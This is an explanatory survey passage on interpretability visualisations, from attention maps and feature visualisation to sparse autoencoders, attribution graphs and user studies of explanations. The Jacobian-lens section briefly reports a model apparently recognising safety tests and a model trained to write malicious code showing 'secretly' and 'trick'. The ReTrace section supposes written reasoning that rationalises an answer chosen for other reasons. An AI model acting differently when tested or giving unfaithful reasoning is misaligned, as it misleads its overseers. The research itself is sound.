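Transformers, the networks behind current language models, divide their input into tokens, such as parts of words or square patches of an image. An attention head computes a new vector for each token as a weighted average of vectors from all tokens:

new vector for token i = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ × vⱼ

The attention weights aᵢⱼ are positive and add up to 1 for each token i. An attention map for token i colours each word or patch j by its weight aᵢⱼ. The map is easy to draw because the network has already computed the weights, but a transformer with 12 layers of 12 heads has 144 maps to choose from for every token.

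Jain and Wallace questioned whether attention weights explain a prediction, and Wiegreffe and Pinter replied to them. A heat map of the weights can highlight the patch that contributes less to the prediction. Suppose patch A has a weight of 0.9 and patch B a weight of 0.1, but at full weight A's vector would raise the class score by only 0.1 and B's by 5. The map highlights A, although A adds 0.09 to the score and B adds 0.5. If the two vectors were identical, swapping the weights would reverse the map without changing the prediction.

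A defender of attention maps can reply that the swapped weights are not the ones the trained network computes for this image, and that a prediction may have more than one valid explanation. The map correctly shows how the network mixed its vectors. Whether that counts as an explanation depends on the question. The map shows a developer exactly which tokens a head combines, but it can't fully show which patch raised the score because it leaves out the vectors.

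Multiplying each attention weight by the gradient of the class score with respect to that weight supplies the missing part. A then gets 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and B gets 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, which matches their contributions. In a deep transformer, later layers mix vectors that are already mixtures, so one can infer little about an original patch from its weight in the last layer. Attention rollout addresses this by multiplying the weight matrices of successive layers while accounting for skip connections. Gradient versions of rollout use the products of weights and gradients instead. Relevance methods pass the class score back through the attention layers as LRP does in other networks.

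### Image transformers and models that combine images and text

Recent work on image transformers uses all of these methods side by side, and they often disagree. For one eye scan in *qZACH-ViT*, gradient and occlusion maps marked a narrow region near the bottom, while two other maps of the same prediction were much more diffuse. Gradient attention rollout did well in tests that change parts of the image, but after randomisation its maps still had a cosine similarity close to 1 with the originals. *qZACH-ViT* therefore interprets the method's good results cautiously, even though randomisation changed the ranking of the patches.

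Using a larger model does not consistently improve the explanations, according to *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026). Another approach is to design the network for explanation from the start. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents a transformer built to produce patch-level maps, which changed considerably when its layers were randomised.

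Grad-CAM can explain a single word in the output of a model that describes images or answers questions about them, by starting from that word's score. The heat map covers only the image, however. The section on LIME discussed a system that answered "dog" to almost any "What" question. A heat map for that system could highlight the dog in the photograph without showing that the question determined the answer. Explaining such a model requires attributions for the text as well.

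### SketchXplain: drawings instead of heat maps

A heat map marks a region but does not show which of its properties matter. A red patch over a mouth could indicate the mouth's shape, its colour or the wrinkles beside it. *SketchXplain* (Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) replaces the patch with a line drawing.

Their main example is a transformer that recognises six facial expressions. It first predicts concepts, such as a raised inner eyebrow or a dropped jaw, and then derives the expression from them. A version of Grad-CAM for transformers maps where each concept appears in the photograph, and the software adds up these maps, weighted by each concept's importance. Another network turns the photograph into a detailed line drawing, and the software uses the combined map to fade out the unimportant parts. From the remaining lines, it samples 24 curved strokes and adjusts them in 1,000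 steps, which takes about ten seconds. The adjustment uses CLIP, a model that represents images and texts in the same space, to make the sketch more similar to the photograph and to the name of the predicted expression. It also penalises strong curvature.

Zhang and colleagues describe the result as a rationalisation, not an account of the model's internal mechanism. The adjustment towards the predicted label is a particular risk because it could make a prediction seem better founded than it was. For example, if the classifier predicted "happy" for a bad reason, the sketch might still come to look happier.

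In their largest study, 176 people who had passed a screening test looked at faces for 33 to 500 milliseconds. Each face appeared as a photograph, a heat map on its own, a photograph masked by the heat map, a simple outline, a sketch from the earlier program CLIPasso, or a SketchXplain drawing. Participants then named the expression and up to three of the facial movements behind it.

When displays were shown for 33 milliseconds, people named the predicted expression significantly more often with SketchXplain and with the outline than with the photograph, which probably contained too much detail to take in that quickly. With more time, the photograph was best. Heat maps on their own did worst and, unlike the other displays, did not improve with longer viewing. At all durations above 33 milliseconds, people recalled the facial movements better with SketchXplain than with any other display except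 the full photograph.

The comparison with isolated heat maps is unfair, because people normally see a heat map on top of the image. The masked photograph is a fairer comparison, and SketchXplain still beat it on recalling facial movements. More importantly, participants had to name the expression the picture conveyed, not predict what the classifier would do with another face or find out why it had made a mistake. The study therefore shows that sketches communicate an expression and its visible signs quickly, but it does not test whether they help people understand the classifier. Zhang and colleagues leave the detection of errors to future work.

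A smaller study applied the method to skin cancer. Ten people without clinical training judged photographs of skin lesions overlaid with different drawings and heat maps. They found the heat maps too blurred to show a lesion's border, while the broken strokes of SketchXplain helped some notice irregular edges. But one participant found these strokes more complex than a plain outline and needed more time to understand them.

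## Deep networks: pictures of internal units and representations

A heat map shows which parts of one input affected the output, but not what the units inside the network respond to in general. To find that out, researchers create images that strongly activate a unit, or search for them in a collection of photographs.

### Creating an image for one unit

Feature visualisation creates such an image. The software starts with random noise, computes how each pixel affects the unit's activation, and changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it. It repeats this step many times:

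new image = old image + step size × gradient of the activation

Gradient maps use the same kind of calculation, but they colour the pixels of an existing photograph instead of changing them.

The target can be a single unit, a whole channel or the score of a class. *Feature Visualization* (Olah et al., 2017) mostly uses channels. For classes, it gets better images by raising the score instead of the probability computed from it, because the easiest way to raise the probability is often to make the other classes less likely.

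If the software only maximises the activation, the image fills with noise and fine repeating patterns that never occur in photographs. Regularisation steers the process towards more natural images. One form subtracts a penalty for roughness, the differences between neighbouring pixels. Take two invented images and the score activation − λ × roughness:

| Image | Activation | Roughness | Score, λ = 0 | Score, λ = 0.1 |
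|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine noise | 12 | 40 | 12 | 8 |
| Broad stripes | 9 | 5 | 9 | 8.5 |

Both columns show the same unit, but the image is noise without the penalty and stripes with it. The penalty also suppresses sharp edges, even if the unit responds to them.

Another form of regularisation shifts, rotates or rescales the image at random before each step, which favours patterns that activate the unit in any position. The most realistic images come from adding a generative model trained on real photographs. However, Olah and colleagues warn that it may then be unclear which details come from the unit and which from the generative model.

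### Real photographs that activate the unit

The simpler alternative is to run the network on a large collection of photographs and show the ones that activate the unit most. The photographs are realistic, but they contain more than the unit responds to. If a unit responds to dogs' eyes, its top photographs will also show noses and fur. Olah and colleagues argue that synthetic images separate the cause of an activation from things that merely occur alongside it.

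A single synthetic image can also mislead. For one unit, the image looked like the top of a dog's head, with both eyes. Olah and colleagues then generated several images at once, using an objective that favored differences between them. Some of these had no eyes, which suggested that the unit responded mainly to fur texture. The top photographs broadly confirmed this, and one showed a spoon with a fur-like texture.

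### Which images help people predict a unit's response

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) compared synthetic images with real photographs. Participants saw reference images for a channel of the Inception V1 network and then chose which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with photographs. On correct answers, they were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. With only one reference image, they were right 65% of the time with a synthetic image and 73% with a photograph.

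The main experiment had only ten participants, but a second one with 23 people found the same advantage for photographs. Experts did no better than lay people. The comparison favored photographs because they came from the same collection as the test images. But people who use these explanations usually want to know how a network handles real images, so real images are a suitable test.

The test did not check the claim about causes directly, because the two new photographs could differ in many ways. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, therefore used two copies of the same photograph, each with a square patch covering a different area. One patch reduced the unit's activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants chose which copy they thought had the higher activation.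 Crowd workers were right about 67% of the time with synthetic images, 66% to 67% with other kinds of reference image, including photographs, and 60% with none. Synthetic images had no clear advantage on a task meant to suit them, and no kind of reference image helped much.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) ran a larger experiment on 767 units in nine image networks, reported in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. Photographs helped participants more than synthetic images did for every network, with about 80% of answers correct. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than Inception V1, which was almost a decade old.

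These results came from an easy version of the task, in which the test photographs had the highest and lowest activations in the whole collection. For two networks, the researchers repeated the task with slightly less extreme photographs, from the 99th percentile of activations. Accuracy fell close to chance with synthetic images and also dropped sharply with photographs. People could recognise a unit's strongest responses but had learned little about its ordinary ones.

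Newer methods may produce more helpful images. *VITAL* (2025) reports that, in a study with 58 participants, its synthetic images were easier to understand than those of earlier methods. The participants' tasks included describing an image in a word or short phrase.

### How the network processes synthetic images

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested whether a network processes a synthetic image in the same way as the photographs it is supposed to explain. They used the class units in the last layer of Inception V1, because their meaning is known. A synthetic image for "cat" should activate roughly the same units in the earlier layers as photographs of cats do. For each layer, the similarity can be put on a scale:

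(similarity of synthetic image and cat photographs − similarity of different classes) / (similarity of cat photographs to each other − similarity of different classes)

A value of 1 means that the synthetic image resembles cat photographs as much as they resemble each other, and 0 means that it resembles them no more than an aeroplane photograph does. The average over all classes stayed near 0 in the first two thirds of the layers and rose only after that. Differences in the lowest layers would be acceptable, since a drawing of a cat can also differ from a photograph in colour and texture, but the low values extended into layers thought to detect parts of objects.

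Synthetic images are also limited mathematically. Each one approximates the input that activates a unit most, and the highest point of a function does little to determine the rest of it. Suppose two units have the activations x and x¹⁰ for an input x between 0 and 1. Both are lowest at 0 and highest at 1, so their pictures would be identical. At x = 0.8, however, the first has an activation of 0.8 and the second about 0.11. Geirhos and colleagues prove that for neural networks in general, knowing the inputs with the highest and lowest activations does not guarantee even a correct guess about whether another input's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

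The pictures contain some information even without a guarantee, as the 82% in the experiment by Borowski and colleagues shows. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using the pictures to form hypotheses but not to confirm them, and always together with photographs. They also show that someone with access to a network can deliberately make its pictures misleading.

### Maps of activations: t-SNE and UMAP

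Plotting many photographs by their activations, as described in the first section, requires a projection method that places points from a space with hundreds of dimensions on a plane. Multidimensional scaling, used for the maps of forests, preserves all distances as closely as possible. The popular methods t-SNE and UMAP are designed mainly to preserve neighbourhoods.

For each point i, t-SNE turns the distance d to another point j into a similarity proportional to

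exp(−d²/(2σᵢ²)).

The software chooses each width σᵢ so that every point has about the same effective number of neighbours, a setting called perplexity. The similarity between two points on the plane is proportional to 1/(1 + distance²). The software moves the points on the plane until these similarities match the original ones as closely as possible.

Points that are close together on a t-SNE map usually have similar activations, although some neighbours end up apart and some unrelated points end up side by side. The size of a cluster means little. If the points in one cluster are ten times as far apart as those in another, σᵢ is also about ten times as large, the similarities are the same, and t-SNE draws both clusters at about the same size. The gaps between clusters are also unreliable, because the similarity is practically zero at both 10σ and 100σ. Two clusters on opposite sides of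 the map may therefore be no more different than two adjacent ones.

UMAP links each point to its nearest neighbours, then pulls linked points together and pushes others apart. The analyst chooses the number of neighbours, and this can create or dissolve clusters. Take two invented data sets with points along a line:

| Positions | Neighbours per point | Separate groups of linked points |
|---|---|---|
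| 0, 1, 2.1, 3.1, 4.2, 5.2 | 1 | 3 |
| 0, 1, 2.1, 3.1, 4.2, 5.2 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 to 4 and 10 to 14, in steps of 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 0 to 4 and 10 to 14, in steps of 1 | 5 | 1 |

The first data set is almost evenly spaced, but with one neighbour per point it splits into three pairs. The second has a real gap between two groups. With four neighbours per point, each point's neighbours are all in its own group, but with five, every point has at least one in the other group, and the links across the gap pull the two groups together.

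An analyst should therefore draw the map with several settings and random starting positions, and trust only clusters that appear in most versions. It also helps to report how many of each point's ten nearest neighbours in the original data are still among its ten nearest on the map.

### Activation atlases

A map of points shows which activations are similar but not what they represent, so an activation atlas replaces the points with pictures. It divides the map into a grid, averages the activations in each cell and uses feature visualisation to create an image for each average. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) presents an atlas of Inception V1 with regions for many things, including animal ears, plants, buildings and food. The label on each cell is the class that its average activation supports most, according to a linear approximation. Larger cells contain more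 activations.

An atlas shows a whole layer at once, but both the layout of the map and the meaning of its synthetic images are uncertain. Averaging the activations in each cell can add another error. If half of them are (10, 0) and half are (0, 10), the average is (5, 5), and the picture shows a combination that no photograph in the cell produced. A reader can check a cell by looking at the photographs that produced its activations.

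### Why one unit responds to unrelated things

Olah and colleagues found a unit that responded to cats, foxes and car bodies. Such units are called polysemantic. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units. A feature here is a pattern the network has learned, such as "fur", not an input variable. Each feature corresponds to a combination of units, and each unit takes part in several features.

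Suppose a layer has only two units, and its three features produce these activations:

| Feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 |
| Boat | 0 | 1 |
| Car | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Unit 1 responds to both cats and cars, so the photographs that activate it most would look like a strange mixture. But if only one feature occurs at a time, the activations of the two units together identify that feature.

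Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel found that the larger of their nine networks did not have clearer units, even though larger networks have more units to assign.

### Splitting activations with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that tries to recover the features. It turns a layer's activations x into a longer list of feature activations f, most of them zero, and then reconstructs x from the list. Training minimises

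squared reconstruction error + λ × sum of the feature activations.

In the example, the autoencoder has to reconstruct the activations (0.71, 0.71). It can do so with "car" alone at a strength of 1, or with "cat" and "boat" at 0.71 each. Both reconstructions are exact, but the strengths in the second add up to 1.42, so the penalty is lower for "car". This is usually the right choice if features rarely occur together, but the autoencoder would wrongly activate "car" for a photograph that contained a faint cat and a faint boat.

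The result also depends on λ and on how many features the analyst allows. A short list might contain one feature for dogs, while a longer list has several for different breeds, and neither is the only correct one. The reconstruction is never perfect for a real network, so some of the activation belongs to no feature and appears in no picture.

### Feature dashboards

An autoencoder for a language model can have millions of features, all without names. A dashboard collects evidence about one of them on a single page. It usually shows the following:

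- The top examples are the passages with the highest activations, with each word coloured by the feature's activation.
- A histogram shows how often the feature is active and how strongly, sometimes with example passages for each range.
- Two lists show the output words that the feature makes more likely and less likely.

The word lists are least reliable in early layers. The simplest way to compute them, the logit lens, treats the activation as if it were in the final layer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) notes that representations change between layers and that the logit lens gives uninterpretable results in earlier ones.

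Either a person or another language model writes a short label based on the top examples. To test it, one gives the label to someone who has not seen the examples and asks them to predict where the feature will be active in new passages. Suppose the label is "legal contracts", and the results for 1,000 new passages are as follows:

| | Feature active | Feature inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | 40 | 10 |
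| Other text | 160 | 790 |

The feature is active in 80% of the contracts, but only 20% of the passages that activate it are contracts. The top examples might still all be contracts if contracts activate the feature most strongly. The histogram would show many weaker activations that the label does not explain. The harder image task exposed the same weakness, so a good test includes passages with moderate activations.

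Researchers also raise or lower the feature's activation while the model generates text, because predicting activations does not show what the feature does in the network. If the label is right, raising the activation should make the text sound more like a contract.

### Attribution graphs

A dashboard describes one feature at a time, whereas an attribution graph shows how features combine to produce one output word. Anthropic introduced attribution graphs for language models in 2025.

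The graph describes a replacement model. It swaps the transformer's feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, for sparse features trained to imitate their output. For the prompt being studied, it also keeps the attention weights from the original run and adds error terms that make up for any remaining difference, so its output matches the original model's exactly.

The nodes of the graph are the input tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible output words. An edge shows how much one node contributes directly to another. Because the attention weights are fixed, these contributions simply add up. Take the invented prompt "The currency of the country whose capital is Oslo is the", which the model completes with "krone". Just before the output is a feature that raises the probability of "krone", and it receives these contributions:

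| Source | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Feature "Norway" | 3 |
| Feature "currency" | 2 |
| Token "Oslo", directly | 1 |
| 40 minor features | 2 |
| Error terms | 2 |

The full graph for a real prompt is far too large to read. Pruning removes the nodes with the least influence on the output, such as the 40 minor features here. An analyst then uses each remaining feature's dashboard to help group and name the features. The resulting picture shows a chain from "Oslo" to "Norway" to "krone", but the three named sources account for only 6 of the 10 units. For a harder prompt, most of the input could come from error terms, in which case the graph would explain very little.

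The replacement model is a surrogate, so it can match the original model's output without using the same steps. Researchers check the steps by intervening in the original model, for example by suppressing the "Norway" feature and activating "Japan" in its place. If the answer changes to "yen", the original model uses the country as an intermediate step. If the answer remains "krone", a direct association between Oslo and the krone may be strong enough on its own, and the graph overstates the role of the country. Even a successful test does not explain why the model attended to "Oslo", because the graph takes the attention weights as given.

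### Words the model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues translate activations directly into words, without training an autoencoder. At each layer, a transformer stores a list of numbers for every token, and later layers read and update it. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, measures how a small change to this list would affect the words the model produces, at the same position or later. The effect depends on the prompt, so they average it over positions and over 1,000 prompts. This gives one matrix J per layer. For a list of numbers h, the lens computes

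word scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h)),

where W is the model's own conversion from its final layer to words, norm is a rescaling step, and softmax turns the results into positive numbers that add up to 1. The words with the highest scores are those that h tends to make the model say across many contexts.

Because the lens averages effects over prompts, it can rank a weak effect that occurs in many prompts above a strong one that occurs in few. Suppose an activation raises the score of "Paris" by 6 in one of ten prompts and has no effect on it in the others, while it raises the score of "capital" by 2 in all ten. The average effects are 0.6 and 2, so the lens ranks "capital" first.

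The interactive display is a table with a column for each position in the text and a row for each layer, and each cell contains the top-ranked word. Users can pin words to see how their ranks change across positions and layers in a heat map and line charts. In one example, Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 received the instruction "Count to five and introspect deeply." It wrote only the numbers, but in the middle layers the lens ranked words such as "halfway", "done", "thoughts" and "consciousness" highly. "Halfway" and "done" appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. In the last few layers, the display switched to the next word of the output.

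Gurnee and colleagues report that these representations do more than prepare the model's output. With them suppressed, the model still wrote fluently but did worse at more complex reasoning. In safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared in the lens, which suggests that the model had recognised the test. Removing these representations could reveal hidden harmful behaviour. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick".

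Based on these findings, the researchers compared the representations to the global workspace, an idea from a neuroscience theory that says information becomes consciously accessible when many brain processes can use it. They found similarities in function but only some in structure, and they take no position on whether the model has subjective experience.

The interventions are stronger evidence than the lens's displays, which have several limits. Without an extension, the lens covers only single-token concepts, and its results are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. There are also more word directions than dimensions, so an activation can be broken down into words in many ways. Finally, a user who pins "consciousness" will look for patterns in its rank and may overlook hundreds of less interesting words that rank just as high.

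Published replies have mostly concerned the comparison with consciousness. Anthropic invited several experts to contribute to its *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, including Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory that inspired the study. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) say that they exchanged several rounds of comments with a member of the Anthropic team and that the report changed partly in response to their questions. Their commentary is therefore closer to a peer review than to an independent test. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model and concludes that the study demonstrates neither the presence nor the absence of subjective experience.

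### ReTrace: displaying written reasoning

Many recent language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text needs no special tools to read, but it can run to thousands of words. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) presents a display for organising it.

The software splits the reasoning of the model DeepSeek-R1 into steps, one per line. A second language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, sorts the steps into four phases: defining the problem, finding a first solution, checking it and giving the final answer. It also summarizes each phase. One layout shows the phases as four coloured blocks, and the other arranges them along a timeline on which longer phases take up more space. In both, clicking a phase reveals its parts, and another click reveals the original text.

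In one example, a girl needs 100 dollars for a wallet. She has 50, and her relatives give her 15 and 30. In the second phase, the model correctly finds that she still needs 5 dollars. It then recalculates the sum, rereads the question and sets up an equation, all with the same result. The display groups these repetitions under one heading, while a reader of the plain text has to work through them.

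In a user study, 18 people each examined three reasoning texts, one as plain text and one in each layout.

| Measure | Plain text | Blocks | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of participants' summaries, 0 to 2 (median) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Error in estimating the share of checking, in percentage points (median) | 14.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Found the step where the model became confident | 11 of 18 | 13 of 18 | 8 of 18 |
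| Judged the final answer correctly | 17 of 18 | 17 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Perceived workload (median, lower is better) | 20.5 | 12.5 | 15.0 |

The largest difference is the least informative, because both layouts display the share of checking and participants only had to read it off. Summaries were somewhat better with ReTrace, but participants were worse at finding the confident step with the timeline than with plain text. The time people took did not differ significantly. All but one participant preferred one of the layouts to plain text. The problems were easy enough that people could judge the answers without much help, so the study doesn't show whether the display helps them catch a wrong answer.

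ReTrace shows text that a model produced, which need not match the computation behind its answer. Felder and colleagues state that they make no claim about whether the two match. Suppose a model answers "B" to a multiple-choice question because B was correct in all previous examples, but writes out a plausible calculation that leads to B. ReTrace would sort this calculation into neat phases, and a reader might then trust the answer more. Moving the correct option to another position would be a better test. If the model still answers "B" and writes a new calculation to support it, the written reasoning did not determine the answer.

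## What people understand from these pictures

Readers can draw wrong conclusions even from an exact picture of a model. Researchers test this with experiments, but they use "understanding" to mean several different things.

### Four measures of understanding

A study can measure whether people:

- predict what the model will output for a given case
- notice when the model is wrong
- make better decisions with the model's help
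- feel that they understand the model

The study of 47 students with decision sets mostly tested the first, and the study of huskies and wolves came close to the second. The same picture can improve one measure and worsen another. Suppose the rent model from the first section predicts 860 for a flat of 50 square metres with a balcony. The flat has no heating, which the model ignores, and its true rent is 600. One reader sees the weights and works out the 860 herself, but the sum distracts her from the missing heating, and she estimates a rent of 840. Another reader sees only the prediction and can't tell where it comes from, but he notices the missing heating and estimates 650. The weights helped the first reader predict the model's output but made her estimate of the rent worse, and she may still feel she understands the model better than he does.

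### Visible weights and apartment prices

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested for such effects in four experiments with 3,800 crowd workers. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The model used either two features (number of bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and participants either saw its weights or did not. All participants saw all eight features of the same apartments, and the two models gave the same rounded prediction for all but one apartment. Any difference between the groups therefore comes almost entirely from how the model was presented.

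In the first experiment, each participant practiced on ten apartments and then saw twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed the model's prediction, saw the actual prediction and then estimated the price themselves. The last two apartments were unusual. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms. Both models add $350,000 per bathroom, so the two extra bathrooms raised the prediction by $700,000. A participant whose estimate stayed close to the model's had not noticed that this prediction was too high.

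The table gives p-values, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the presentation had no effect. Values below 0.05 count as significant.

| Experiment | Participants | Predicting the model, two visible weights | Following the model on ordinary apartments, two visible weights | Correcting the three-bathroom apartment, visible weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: New York prices | 1,250 | Better (p < 0.001) | No significant difference (p = 0.50) | Worse (p = 0.003) |
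| 2: prices divided by ten | 750 | Better (p < 0.001) | No significant difference (p = 0.63) | Worse (p < 0.001) |
| 3: own estimate first | 1,000 | | No significant difference (p = 0.38) | No significant difference (p = 0.85) |
| 4: without a warning | 397 | | | Worse (p < 0.001) |
| 4: with a warning | 403 | | | No significant difference (p = 0.996) |

The third column compares two visible weights with all other versions, and the fourth compares them with eight hidden weights. The last column compares visible with hidden weights.

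People who saw a model with two visible weights were best at predicting its output, but they did not follow it more closely. Doing so would have improved their estimates for ordinary apartments, where the model was more accurate than the people who adjusted its predictions. Participants with any version of the model made more accurate estimates than a group without one. In the first experiment, the four versions led to about equally accurate estimates, so the benefit came from the model's predictions rather than the visible weights. Participants with two visible weights were slightly more confident in the model than those with eight hidden ones, but this difference did not reappear in the second experiment.

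In the first two experiments, participants who saw a model with eight visible weights did worst at predicting the model's output, following it and estimating prices. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the tests in the table.

The researchers suspected that the weights distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. In the third experiment, participants priced every apartment before they saw the model, and the disadvantage of visible weights disappeared. The fourth experiment tested the idea more directly by warning some participants that the apartment was unusual. Among those who were warned, people who saw the weights corrected the model's price for the three-bathroom apartment just as well as people who didn't. For a second, even stranger apartment, the remaining difference was not significant (p = 0.10). A designer could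 therefore keep the weights visible and flag unusual cases, or ask users for their own estimate first.

The samples were large, but all four experiments used the same kind of model and the same task, and the participants were not property experts. People who could see eight features may also have distrusted a model that used only two of them.

### Five explanations for neural networks

Anyone can predict the output of a model with two visible weights after a little practice. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested whether explanations help people predict the output of neural networks. Their participants were 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. They used two networks, one that classified film reviews as positive or negative and one that predicted from a table of personal data whether someone earned over $50,000 a year.

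In the first of two tests, students studied 16 examples with the network's predictions and then predicted its output for new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted again. In the second test, they saw an input with the network's output and predicted what the network would do with an edited version, first without and then with an explanation of the original output. The network was wrong on half of the original inputs, so students could not succeed by guessing the true answer. They also had to answer every question, whereas the students in the anchors study could say "I don't know".

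Besides LIME and anchors, the study included a series of edits that changes the prediction ("decision boundary"), a similar example from the data ("prototype") and a combination of all four. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after students saw the explanations.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Income table | New cases | Edited cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** (p = 0.014) | +5.7 | +5.3 |
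| Anchors | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** (p = 0.032) |
| Combination | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the two changes in bold were significant. With 20 comparisons, an average of one would be significant even if no explanation had any effect. But the study was too small to rule out useful effects, because the 95% confidence intervals extend 8 to 13 points to either side. In the first test, part of any gain may come from studying the examples a second time, since no group restudied them without explanations.

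A correct explanation may not help with a new case. In one failure, the network classified a review containing the word "bittersweet" as positive, and the anchor was that word alone. The edited review had "teary" instead, along with two other changes. The anchor no longer applied, so it gave no information about the new output. Across all explanation types, only 7 of 13 answers to this question were correct.

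Students also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. For the income table, the combination had one of the highest average ratings, 5.1, but raised accuracy by only 0.3 points. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with more correct predictions. For the film reviews, they estimated that a rating of 5 instead of 4 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. A small relationship is still possible, but designers have little reason to expect that choosing the explanation users rate highest will help those users predict the model's output better.

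### Heat maps of correct and incorrect predictions

Early studies of heat maps typically asked people which explanation seemed more reasonable or which model they trusted more. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) instead tested whether people could tell a network's correct predictions from its mistakes. They ran 19 studies with 50 crowd workers each, on photographs of birds and everyday objects. They hid the class names so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

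They compared Grad-CAM with three networks designed to be explainable. BagNet adds up evidence from small patches of the image. ProtoPNet compares parts of the image with typical patches from the training photographs, and ProtoTree arranges such comparisons in a decision tree.

In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and said whether they believed the prediction. In the other, they saw explanations for four possible classes and picked the one they thought was correct, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The table shows the results for birds.

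| Method | Believed, prediction correct | Believed, prediction wrong | Picked the true class, prediction correct | Picked the true class, prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% | |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% | |

People believed most predictions, whether or not they were correct. In a t-test on the published averages and standard deviations, belief in wrong predictions was significantly above one half for Grad-CAM and ProtoTree, but not for the other two methods. By the same test, participants picked the true class more often than by guessing with all four methods when the network was right, but only with BagNet when it was wrong. For photographs of objects, participants did not do significantly better than guessing with either Grad-CAM (30.0%) or BagNet (26.0%)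 when the network was wrong.

A faithful heat map can look sensible even when the prediction is wrong. If a network confuses two species of sparrow, it may rely on the bird's head for both, and the map will correctly mark the head. Automatic scores would not have revealed the problem. Kim and colleagues checked three common measures of how well a heat map locates the object and found almost no correlation with people's confidence in the prediction.

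Participants nevertheless valued the explanations. On average, they would have switched to a model without explanations only if it were 6.2 percentage points more accurate in low-risk uses and 10.9 points more accurate in high-risk ones. They rated their own understanding between "fair" and "good", and lowered this rating by a small but statistically significant amount after seeing their scores.

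Hiding the class names made the task artificial, because participants could not check, for example, whether the map for a "woodpecker" prediction marked the beak. The study also had no group without explanations, so participants may have believed wrong predictions partly because of a general tendency to agree. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023), which proposes a rival test, objects that HIVE hid the similarity scores that prototype networks use and asked for finer ratings than people can give reliably. ProtoTree also had up to ten decision steps, of which participants made only the last two themselves. Their poor results with it were probably not due to trouble with decision trees in general, because they answered 86.5% of questions about a simple one correctly.

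### Data scientists looking for planted faults

Developers of these methods can argue that explanations are meant for experts who debug models, not for crowd workers who price apartments or identify birds. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues partly agree. They designed their three-bathroom apartment after seeing the model's large weight for bathrooms, and they note that such a weakness would have been harder to find in a black box. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020) cites work by Kulesza and co-authors as evidence that people debug a model better when their idea of it matches its behaviour. This supports the value of accurate understanding in general, but doesn't establish whether a particular plot produces it. Crowd workers did use LIME to improve the newsgroup classifier, though the classifier's irrelevant words were easy to spot.

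In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists and machine-learning practitioners at a large technology company a model that predicted income from 1994 US census data. Six participants saw the curves of an additive model, and five saw SHAP plots of boosted trees. The researchers had planted four faults in the data and asked about two other problems.

| Problem | What participants could notice | Found by |
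|---|---|---|
| Missing values | A spike at age 38, which replaced the real age of 10% of high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Three different names for federal employees | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Two columns for education that share the importance | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Working hours in four coarse groups | 3 of 11 |
| Outdated data | The model might not work on current data | 10 of 11 |
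| Too few cases | 20 misclassified people are not enough to suggest improvements | 8 of 11 |

Spotting the last two problems takes general experience more than a plot. Participants had 44 chances in total to notice the four planted faults and succeeded 11 times, even though any mention of confusion, suspicion or a need for further tests counted as a success. They still rated their confidence that they understood the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

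Some participants used the plots to explain away a fault. One saw that age 38 had the largest positive effect, did not know why, and concluded that it "makes sense". Others misjudged how much features contributed to a prediction because they did not notice that the plots had different axis ranges. Several trusted the software because it was public and popular, and one of them admitted not fully understanding what SHAP values were.

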